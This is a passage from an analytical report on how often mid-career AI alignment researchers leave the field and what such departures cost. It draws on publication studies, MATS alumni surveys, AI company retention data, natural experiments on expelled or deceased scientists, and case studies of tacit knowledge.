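If these rates applied to mid-career alignment researchers, about 74 of every 100 would become senior at the older group's rate and 60 at the younger group's. In computing, the discipline closest to alignment, departures peaked around the fourth year of publishing. Many scientists first publish during a doctorate, so for them the fourth year is about when they finish it and start their first job.

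Careers had been shortening for decades before that. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) covers astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. In the 1960s it took 35 years for half of an entering group to leave the field, and by the 2010s it took five. Those half-lives correspond to yearly exit rates of about 2% and 13%. Kwiek and Szymula's 2010 group had a somewhat longer half-life, with half still publishing after seven years. One possible reason is that they included only people with at least two papers, which removes many of the quickest leavers.

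Milojević and colleagues also found that the share of scientists who spend their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a paper, rose from 25% to 60%. These scientists count toward a field's headcount while they are publishing, so the headcount can grow for years without the field adding anyone who chooses its problems. The same could happen in alignment if more of its mid-career people settle into engineering or evaluation roles under somebody else's agenda.

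Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, studied 3.5 million researchers in the United States and found that 10% to 11% of the workforce publish their last paper each year. The rate falls with each additional year a person has been publishing. Boothby and colleagues calculate a field's growth as G = T × (R − 1), where T is the share who leave each year and R is the number of people who enter for each one who leaves. American science had an R of 1.26 between 1990 and 2010, so it grew by nearly 3% a year.

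The same formula shows how easily growth can hide exits in AI safety. If the field grew 25% a year, the rate Kidd cited, and 10% of its people left each year, newcomers would have to equal 35% of headcount each year, or 3.5 for every leaver. Headcount alone would show only the 25% growth.

These rates also vary widely between fields and countries. Boothby and colleagues found turnover of 7% a year in earth and space science and 13% in chemistry, though the two fields grew at similar speeds. Among women in medicine who first published in 2000, Kwiek and Szymula found that 42% were still publishing after ten years in Germany, 69% in Poland and 72% in Portugal. The German and Portuguese figures correspond to about 8.3% and 3.2% stopping each year. The differences between countries probably reflect how each organises and funds research jobs. Alignment has an unusual mix of company posts, small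 nonprofits and short grants, so an exit rate from another field is at best a starting point for estimating the rate in alignment.

### Whether the leavers would have become seniors

The worked example also assumed that people who leave are as capable as people who stay. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) offers evidence against that assumption from machine learning. It examined how researchers adapted to the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) by following people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, and checking who stopped appearing there after 2013. Those who stopped were mostly junior, with fewer papers and citations. Willingness to change topic made no difference to whether researchers stayed.

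If alignment resembles machine learning in this respect, a raw exit rate overstates the loss of future seniors. But junior researchers have had little time to build a record, so a weak record partly reflects how early they are in their careers. Papers and citations are also poor evidence of whether someone would have supervised well.

Milojević and colleagues found that, in their three fields, scientists who published more early on tended to last longer, but early output, citations and early collaboration could not reliably predict who would stay. Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*, a university news release about the same work, reports that output in the first five years correlated with survival for scientists who led papers, but that nothing the team measured predicted it for supporting scientists. These measures would have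 given little help to an employer who hoped to lose only its weaker people, especially among those who mostly worked on other researchers' projects, as most mid-career alignment researchers recently did.

### Why papers are a poor record of alignment careers

A scientist who stops publishing may still be doing science. Kwiek and Szymula warn that their measure doesn't capture moves into teaching, administration or company research. Georgia Tech reports that the three-field study couldn't determine where the scientists who left had gone.

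Studies that trace jobs instead of papers give a different impression. *From goal to outcome* followed 654 biomedical doctoral graduates for ten years after graduation. After one year, 418 of them worked in academic research, and by year ten 246 of those had moved to another type of career. Even so, 53% of the whole group were still in some kind of research job. Counting only exits from academic research would have overstated the loss to research.

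The mismatch is greater in alignment. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, an online forum that databases of journals and conferences don't index. 78% described their current work as alignment research, so at least a tenth of respondents were working on alignment but hadn't published any alignment research in any form.

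Company rules on publication add to the problem. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. A safety researcher working on sensitive topics there may publish much less than before without changing jobs.

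The method also misses some exits. An alignment researcher who joins a team that makes models more powerful can go on publishing at NeurIPS for twenty years without ever being counted as an exit. Because the method misses some exits and counts others that didn't happen, the papers alone can't show whether 6% or 10% would be too high or too low for alignment.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

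The closest thing to a workforce record for alignment is a set of surveys by MATS. The most complete published one went to alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were "working/interning" on alignment or control (how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

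The survey's 46% response rate leaves wide uncertainty about how many alumni stayed in alignment. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, and the 78% of respondents still in the field were 56 people. If everyone who didn't reply had left, only 36% of all alumni would still have been in alignment. If they had all stayed, it would have been 90%. People who have moved on are probably less likely to answer a survey about alignment careers, so the true share is likely below 78%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

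Late repliers may differ from early ones, though the evidence is weak. Two of the three alumni who ticked the capabilities box first answered in September 2024, after the replies that MATS used for its statistics. Adding them would raise the capabilities share from 1.4% to 4.1%. MATS objected that adding only these two would mislead, since several other alumni had also answered late. That objection is fair, and two people are too few to establish a pattern, but only a recount with all the late answers would remove the doubt.

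The 2026 figure of about 80% for MATS alumni in general repeats one from the call for applicants to MATS's ninth programme. That earlier figure covered alumni who had finished before 2025. Neither figure came with a sample size or response rate. The category had also widened from alignment and control to safety and security.

The figure pools recent alumni with older ones, so it can stay near 80% even if many of the older ones leave. Suppose that a programme's total number of alumni grows by half every year, that all of them start out working in the field, and that a tenth of those remaining leave each year. The share still in the field will be 83% every year, because each new group makes up a third of the total, but only 48% of any one group will be left after seven years. MATS has grown at least that fast, from about 157 alumni of the first four programmes to 446 fellows in its 2026 figures.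 A steady 80% is therefore compatible with an exit rate of 10% a year or more, and only a figure for each group by years since finishing would show whether the exit rate is high or low.

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, comes close to providing this. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports 123 responses and breaks down 106 of them by programme. Of those 106 people, 63 came from the seventh programme or later, so they started in the winter of 2024–25 at the earliest. Only ten came from the fourth programme, the group closest to mid-career. Participation was voluntary and skewed towards engaged alumni. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents working at safety organisations, with 50% to 80% or more in its summary and 83% to 100% in the table, so neither range is reliable.

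### Staying in the field without a lasting job

Critics of such figures object that many people who remain in the field may be moving between temporary posts. The 2024 survey is open to this objection because it counted jobs and internships together, and because 29% of respondents worked independently, which often means on a grant of a few months or a year. Independent researchers don't count as exits, but they may have no supervisor.

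One survey respondent commented that they had applied for years to any AI safety job that worked with their constraints, had found short-term grants too stressful, and were starting to doubt whether they could make a difference. Another planned to finish a project and then decide whether to stay in technical research. When MATS asked what would help, 39% of respondents wanted job recommendations. Of the 54% who had applied for a job and got past the first interview, 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 of the 72 respondents, though others may have found work less formally.

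However, MATS's call for its ninth programme lists more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. That is about 44% of the roughly 450 researchers it had trained. These are established employers with senior staff. Some of the 200 may be on fixed-term contracts, but people moving from one fellowship to another can't account for all of the 80%.

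*From goal to outcome* found that the movement of biomedical scientists out of academic, government and nonprofit research matched their movement out of postdoctoral training, and was largely complete five years after graduation. If alignment follows the same pattern, many researchers will leave when a grant or fellowship runs out, with no obvious date on which they decided to leave the field.

### Retention at the large AI companies

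The AI companies publish no exit rates, so outsiders have estimated them from public profiles. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own database of professionals, calculated how many of the people each company had hired at least two years earlier stayed for two years. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies and compared arrivals with departures. Nolan published the results in August 2026.

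| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Yearly exit rate this implies | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The two sets of figures measure different things. A company that is hiring quickly gets a high arrivals ratio even with ordinary losses, so Anthropic's ratio of 22 doesn't mean that it keeps its people four times as well as OpenAI. Boothby and colleagues' formula can separate the effect of hiring from that of departures. Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Dividing growth by the ratio minus one gives yearly exits of about 7% of the starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These estimates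 are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods, but the companies are in the same order as in SignalFire's data. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 to 2 might come from slower hiring as well as more departures.

Neither dataset singles out alignment staff. SignalFire counted all employees, including sales and recruiting staff, from self-written profiles, and it treated Meta as a single company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. Zeki counted only technical staff but left out managers and executives. Its data therefore omit many of the research leads whose departures matter most for supervision, and are more useful for tracking people before they reach that level than after.

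The figures also depend on the comparison. SignalFire ranked Meta last of these four on retention, but three months later, in August 2025, it ranked Meta first among big technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small headcounts and short histories make their retention difficult to assess. Some of the staff who had been at Anthropic for two years in 2025 joined when it was so small that a few dozen people could shift the percentage.

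All of these figures count exits from an employer, not from the field. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. In Zeki's data for the twelve months to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If those shares applied to SignalFire's departure rate of 12% a year, only about 5% of DeepMind's staff would leave each year for somewhere other than those three companies. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different years and different staff, and departures have probably become more common since SignalFire's count.

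Even this calculation doesn't measure exits from alignment, because neither dataset records what people work on when they arrive.

Probably 5% to 10% of mid-career alignment researchers leave the field each year, which is the most defensible guess from these records. Publication records give about 6% and 10% for the comparable years, with errors in both directions. The MATS figures are compatible with 10%, and the employer figures, which include many moves between safety teams, run from 11% to 20%. The 20% column in the worked example would be right only if alignment researchers left their field as often as Meta's employees leave Meta. That could happen among people living on short grants, or after a collapse in funding, but there is no evidence in these records that 20% is the normal rate.

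### Departures that make the news

Published accounts of individual departures can give the person's reason and next job, which the statistics lack. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that he criticised OpenAI when he left for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He stayed in the field, but would count as one of OpenAI's losses in SignalFire's data.

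Nolan's article doesn't cover what happened to the people Leike had supervised, and his move was neutral for the field only if they found another supervisor or followed him. A team can leave with its leader. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had recruited 20 of its staff before she announced her own company in February 2025. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that more people than usual were leaving DeepMind to set up on their own and taking friends with them. The worked example treats exits as independent. If they come in groups, a small team may lose nobody for years and then lose half its people in a month, and its average exit rate would be a poor guide to either period.

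Departures named in the news are a biased sample too. Nolan's 2026 article on DeepMind names 13 people who had left, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, Nobel laureate John Jumper and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Most of the 13 left to start or run other companies, and four went to OpenAI or Anthropic. In Zeki's count of all departures, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so someone relying on the news would overestimate how many people leave to found companies. None of the 13 is known mainly for alignment research. A researcher who leaves a safety nonprofit in their fourth year for a job in finance is very unlikely to appear in such an article.

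A team can also dissolve while its members stay at the company. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors to other projects within the preceding year. An exit rate would count the 13 departures but not the reassignments, and it would not show an alignment team's members moving one by one to product work.

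### The missing cohort study

No public study appears to have followed a group of alignment researchers from their first jobs through mid-career. To measure the exit rate, someone would have to list everyone who entered the field in a given year, check each year what they were doing, and record separately whether they had changed employer, left the field or stopped supervising. They would need to define these categories in advance, since a job such as "alignment and pretraining" could count as staying in the field or leaving it.

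The AI safety field is small enough for a study to track people's careers individually. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* traced 2,284 people who finished a doctorate or postdoc at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory between 1997 and 2020, and Kidd estimates that the whole AI safety field has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time staff. MATS already has the names and start dates of its fellows. A smaller study could follow the method Zeki used to count the AlphaFold2 authors. It would take the author lists of well-known alignment papers from 2021 and look up where each person works now. This would miss people who never published a paper, but it would produce the field's first mid-career exit rate.

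Even a careful study would miss some exits. At an exit rate of 10% a year, a field of the size Kidd gives loses between 200 and 400 people annually, and few of them will write a public statement. A researcher may leave because a grant ends and the next application fails, or may take a software job for a year and not come back. Their profile may still list them as an independent researcher, and their former mentor may assume they are still looking for a post.

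## Natural experiments and workplace studies: what a departure does to those who stay

Even an accurate count of exits would leave out the harm to the people who remain. When a senior researcher left, the worked example counted only the lost capacity to start training newcomers. It assumed that juniors already in training carried on as before and that colleagues' own research did not suffer. Nobody has measured how departures affect either group in alignment teams, but economists have measured both effects among scientists, and management researchers have studied departures from shops, hospitals and banks.

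### The trouble with comparing teams

Suppose a comparison of alignment teams found that those with high turnover published less. The departures might have caused the low output, but people also leave because a project is failing, and a funding cut or a bad manager can cause both departures and low output. The comparison could also understate the harm from departures. A successful team attracts offers from rivals, so it may lose many people and still publish more than a team that nobody wants to poach from.

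A natural experiment avoids much of this problem. An outside event removes people for reasons unrelated to how well their colleagues were doing, and researchers compare the change in the affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Because it compares each group with its own past, permanent differences between the groups don't affect the result. It still assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the event, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends in the years before it.

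Economists have used the Nazi government's expulsion of professors in 1933 and the early deaths of eminent biologists and medical researchers as natural experiments to study how a scientist's departure affects those who stay.

### Students who lost their professors

On 7 April 1933 the new German government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the expulsions to study 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. By the end of 1934 the government had removed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors (here meaning everyone with the right to lecture). Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of its 13. Students in the 15 departments, out of 33, that lost nobody served as the comparison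 group.

The expelled professors made up 18% of the total but accounted for 47% of publications, weighted by citations. They were younger on average than the professors who stayed (43 against 50), and 23 of the 41 did not hold a chair. Many were therefore established researchers who had not yet reached the top of the profession, so they resemble mid-career and newly senior alignment researchers more closely than one might expect from the famous names on the list, such as John von Neumann and Richard Courant.

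Waldinger needed to separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to choose good departments. He scored each professor on papers published between 1925 and 1932, before the expulsions could affect anyone's output, and averaged the scores by department. He then used only the changes in that average that the expulsions caused. He also controlled for the number of students per professor, the year of the doctorate and lasting differences between departments. The table shows his estimates beside the averages for all 690 students. A standard deviation measures the typical spread in quality.

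| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of one standard deviation in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little over half of the average. The effect on becoming a full professor matters most here because it concerns who goes on to run research decades later. In the worked example, the share of newcomers who became senior fell only if more of them left. Waldinger's result suggests that the share can also fall because their teachers have gone, even if every newcomer stays.

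The study probably misses some of the harm because its records cover only students who finished, leaving out anyone who gave up after losing a supervisor. Waldinger limited the influence of the wider political upheaval by comparing departments within the same years, since the government's policies towards universities applied everywhere. Excluding Jewish students, whom the regime harmed directly, did not change the results.

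The loss lasted because the posts stayed empty. A state would not pay both a new professor's salary and the dismissed professor's pension, so it could fill a chair only if the dismissed professor gave up the pension. There were also few suitable candidates who did not already hold a position. The physicist Max Wien wrote to the education minister in late 1934 that 17 of the country's 100 physics chairs were vacant, when ordinary retirements would have left two or three. German universities had a fixed number of posts, which in principle makes a field vacancy-limited, but departures did not quickly open places for more junior academics.

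### Colleagues in the same department

The professors who stayed, by contrast, did not become detectably less productive. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs at German universities from 1925 to 1938. The government had dismissed about 14% of physicists, 13% of chemists and 18% of mathematicians. Scientists in the hardest-hit departments did not publish less after 1933 than those elsewhere, and even the loss of very distinguished colleagues made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that working near good colleagues makes a scientist more productive.

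A null result like this could be misleading if, for example, the scientists who stayed took over the departed scientists' laboratories or worked harder to win their vacant chairs. Waldinger (2009), a draft of the same paper, tested several such explanations. Scientists in affected departments were no more likely to be promoted or to sign a public declaration of support for Hitler, and there was no sign that they received extra research grants. The result also held for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had no laboratories to take over. When the analysis treated the expulsions as if they had happened in 1930, when none took place, it showed no difference in trends between the two groups of departments.

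A more plausible explanation is that members of a German department rarely worked together. Only 4% of physicists' papers, 5% of chemists' and 3% of mathematicians' had a coauthor on the staff of the same university. In the same draft, a physicist who lost a coauthor of average quality became about 13% less productive, and a chemist 16.5%. The drop appeared only among people who had written together in the previous four years. These coauthor figures deserve less weight than the local result because the published abstract leaves them out.

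An alignment team whose members run experiments and write papers together is more like a group of coauthors than a German physics department. The 2012 paper is therefore not evidence that such a team can lose a member without harm to the others.

### Collaborators of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) gives the best estimate of how much a departure harms the colleagues who stay. Among 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, the team found 112 who had died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They excluded 136 others whose colleagues could have seen the death coming and adjusted beforehand. The 112 had written papers with 5,267 other medical-school faculty members. The team matched nearly all of these coauthors with a control who had a similar career age, past output and collaboration history, but whose elite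 collaborator did not die.

After the star's death, the coauthors' publication output, weighted by journal standing, fell by about 8%. Part of that fall was the loss of joint papers with the star, but output still fell by about 5% when those were excluded. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so losses of 5% to 8% each add up to the yearly output of roughly two and a half to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost output.

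The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators take time to use up a star's last ideas and may not feel the absence until their next grant application, since US medical grants typically run three to five years. An employer who checked a team's output a year after somebody left would have seen very little of the decline.

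Azoulay and colleagues tried to work out what the coauthors had lost. If the star had mainly supplied money and contacts, coauthors of well-connected or especially well-funded stars should have suffered more, but they didn't. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those far away. But on the study's coefficients, the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the rest. The team concludes that the star had been a source of ideas that nobody else replaced, but concedes that it could not rule out every form of influence, such as putting in a word with a journal editor.

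This fits Waldinger's findings reasonably well, since both studies found large effects among collaborators and none from sharing a building. They differ on old collaborations. In the German draft only recent coauthors suffered, whereas in the American data the average pair had last published together nine years before the death, and recent coauthors did not fare significantly worse than others.

In the American data, the loss shrank steadily with the coauthor's career age and was no longer distinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their last degree. Together with the results for the German students, this suggests that people depend less on any one senior colleague as they build up their own contacts and ideas. Waldinger similarly concluded, in the abstract of one version of *Peer Effects in Science*, that the local department matters most to young researchers who don't yet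 have a professional network outside it. The collaborators' study cannot test the youngest group directly, because it included former trainees only if they had become faculty members and were at least five years past their degree when the star died.

The study also provides little evidence about how much an ordinary colleague's departure affects those who stay. The stars belonged to the top 5% of their profession, and the deaths of the most heavily cited seem to have had the largest effects. Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of "humdrum" coauthors to have smaller effects.

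### Fields that opened up afterwards

A scientist's departure can hurt collaborators without hurting the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected the papers by any author that were most similar in title, abstract and keywords. The study compared the resulting 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by similar scientists who were still alive, excluding the eminent scientists' own papers from the counts.

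Collaborators published less in these subfields after the death, consistent with the earlier study. People who had never worked with the star published so much more that the subfields grew relative to the controls. Most of the newcomers came from other fields rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

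Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep others out. They think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leading figure in a subject. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Entry was weaker where the star's former collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

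Some people in alignment worry that a handful of founders set most of the field's agendas, and the 2019 paper gives them reason to think a founder's departure might do some good. But that benefit came from the loss of someone whose reputation had discouraged outsiders from entering. A researcher four or five years into a career rarely has such a reputation. When one leaves, colleagues lose a collaborator and outsiders have no new reason to enter.

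Entry after a departure also depends on a supply of outsiders. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and many of them could move into a neighbouring subject without much retraining. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, and high-energy physics, where they are huge. Researchers could enter alignment from machine learning, a large neighbouring field, but no comparable study shows how much entry follows a departure.

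### What mentoring records can add

Natural experiments are rare, but larger observational datasets exist. In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) analysed 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences to see what was associated with publishing in the most-cited journals during and after training. Mentees who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor, or who trained alongside more peers, published more in those journals during training but less after graduation. Keeping up coauthor relationships from training had the most consistent positive association with later output.

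The data can't establish that a junior who depends heavily on one mentor is badly placed if the mentor leaves. Mentors may write most often with students who need the most help, and those students might have published less later under anyone. A graduate who takes a job in industry will stop writing with old coauthors and stop publishing in leading journals, so the broken ties would be a result of leaving, not its cause. Zeng and colleagues tried to limit such problems by matching mentees who were alike on measured characteristics and comparing ties in the first three years after graduation with output in later years. Matching cannot balance anything the records omit, such as ambition or a job offer, and a decision made in the first year would affect both periods.

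The researchers describe their analyses as observational and don't claim to have identified causes. Their sample excludes mentor-mentee pairs who had no joint publication before the mentee graduated, which left 43% of the 556,256 pairs they could link to publication records. The mentees whose training went worst are probably among those excluded.

### Who leaves, and how many at once

Waldinger's list of departments also shows why a turnover rate is a poor measure of loss. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, or 43%, but the department's average quality rose because the government had expelled people with weaker publication records. Leipzig lost two of eight, or 25%, and its average fell. Ten of the 18 departments that lost anyone ended up with a higher average. Aachen's students still had four professors instead of seven, so the higher average did not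 necessarily mean better teaching.

In *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, a theoretical paper on workplaces generally, Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013) argue that a turnover rate leaves out most of what determines the damage. They propose looking at how capable the leavers, the remaining staff and the replacements are, which positions the departures affected, and whether the departures came together or were spread out.

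Suppose two alignment teams of ten people each lose two in a year, a turnover rate of 20%. One loses a junior engineer in February and another in November, and replaces each with a former fellow the team already knows. The other loses its only two supervisors in the same month. If each supervised three people, six of the eight who remain have nobody to direct their work. The first team will probably be back to normal within months, while the second may lose some of the six as well.

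Research that averages over such differences finds only a weak relationship between turnover and performance. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance. The correlation was the same for resignations, slightly stronger for job cuts (−0.17), and close to zero for individual dismissals (−0.01). The near-zero figure makes sense if employers mostly dismiss weak performers. These are correlations, with all the problems of comparing teams, so they cannot show how much harm a resignation does, but they do show that the kind of departure matters.

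The effect of turnover also depends on the kind of work. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used four years of monthly records from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The relationship was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures. In stores that followed the procedures closely, higher turnover did no measurable harm.

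Some alignment work could benefit from the same discipline. A team that runs a fixed set of safety tests on each new model can write down the steps for a replacement to follow. But the most valuable parts of knowing how to choose the next problem are hard to put in a manual, so an alignment team can't protect itself against losing a research lead the way a shop can protect itself against losing a sales assistant.

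### What stays behind with the employer

The losses described so far fall on the people who stay. Two studies suggest that the person who leaves also loses something, because part of what they could do depended on where they worked.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period, and measured their performance by patients' death rates. Surgeons who had recently done more operations at a hospital got better results there, but extra operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Surgeons were presumably no less skilled when they worked elsewhere, so some of the gain from practice must have come from familiarity with a particular hospital, such as its staff and equipment. The design is persuasive because it compares the same surgeons at different hospitals.

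Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star analysts at investment banks, who research companies and recommend shares. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for analysts who moved alone or joined a firm with weaker capabilities. Analysts who brought colleagues with them or moved to a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

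Some of the drop might have been a return to normal performance, since an analyst is most likely to become a star and attract an offer after an unusually good year. But that would affect analysts who moved in groups equally, so the difference between them and those who moved alone is better evidence that colleagues mattered than the drop itself. Still, the analysts chose how to move, and those who could persuade a team to follow them may have been better to begin with.

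If the same holds in alignment, even a move within the field can set research back. A research lead who leaves a large AI company for a small nonprofit may lose access to computing power, internal tools and the engineers who knew how to use them, and may do worse for years. Moving with the whole team would protect the lead's own work, but the old employer would lose the people who could have continued the work there. The results for analysts who joined stronger firms suggest that a move need not hurt, and a researcher who joins an organisation with better supervision might become more productive.

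### From expulsions and deaths to resignations

Resignations differ from the events in these studies in ways that push the likely cost both up and down.

| Difference in alignment | Likely effect on the loss to those who stay |
|---|---|
| A researcher who resigns can still answer questions and finish joint papers | Smaller |
| Most leavers are not the leading figures in their subject | Smaller |
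| Team members usually work on shared projects | Larger than in German departments |
| Few other people can supervise a given topic | Larger |
| A resignation may prompt colleagues to consider leaving | Larger |

The effect in the first row depends on where the person goes. Most expelled German professors emigrated at once, so their students could hardly continue working with them. An alignment researcher who takes a university post may keep advising former juniors for a year, but one who joins a competitor with strict confidentiality rules may be able to tell them very little.

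The last row is the hardest to learn about from natural experiments. A resignation, unlike a sudden death, can be evidence about whether the job is worth keeping. If a respected researcher leaves because they no longer think an agenda will work, the people on it may draw the same conclusion, and some of them may be right. The loss of output that follows would then partly reflect better information. The studies of deaths and expulsions cannot show how often this happens.

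The size of the field also matters. When a professor at an American medical school died, coauthors had thousands of other faculty members to turn to, and the closest collaborators seemed to make up some of the loss by writing with others. The AI safety field has only a few thousand full-time staff, and far fewer can supervise work on any one topic. The percentages from the life sciences may therefore understate the loss to a junior alignment researcher, though they may overstate it for an experienced one who was about to change topics anyway.

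Alignment organisations could produce better evidence from their own records. People sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the team's work, such as a refused visa, an illness or a partner's job in another country. An employer or fellowship programme could compare the juniors of those people with similar juniors whose supervisors stayed, checking two or three years later whether each was still in the field and had begun to supervise others. A single organisation would have too few cases to support firm conclusions, so several would have to agree on how to record why people left. They would need to record the reasons at the time, before anyone knew how the juniors had turned out.

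## Case histories of lost know-how: why experience is more than headcount

The studies of expelled professors and dead scientists measured the damage to those who remained, but not what the missing person had known. Part of that was tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a list of instructions.

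Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody recorded it. When someone resigns, a few weeks of careful note-taking can preserve this knowledge, but not skills that are hard to put into words.

### Copying a laser from published papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser early in 1970, two years after first getting one to work. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists the technique had come from. The laser suited his study because it was small and cheap, and either worked or didn't. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

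Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was growing. The laboratories learned from others that already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, somebody moved to another laboratory for a long period. A single visit was often not enough, and laboratories whose first attempt failed went back with more questions. Two people reported that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

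A correct circuit diagram could still mislead someone building a laser. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

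The successful laboratories did not always know which details mattered either. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

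The papers failed partly because of tacit knowledge, but also because some scientists withheld information from competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never gave enough information for anyone else to repeat the work. A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the people who wrote it. Collins also thought his case was unusually suitable for showing tacit knowledge, because the technique was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in training. The study is good evidence that a document can leave out something decisive without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence of how often that happens.

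Teaching other laboratories also took time from the few people able to do it. One of the laser's inventors said conferences and lectures had halted his development programme for a full year. The government laboratory that helped most of the British groups became harder to reach as enquiries accumulated.

### Weapons designers without successors

The laboratories Collins studied could always telephone somebody for help. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) considered what would happen if nobody were left to ask. They argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the existing designers, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented. Textbooks would still contain the physics, but anyone restarting the work would have to redevelop the practical skills.

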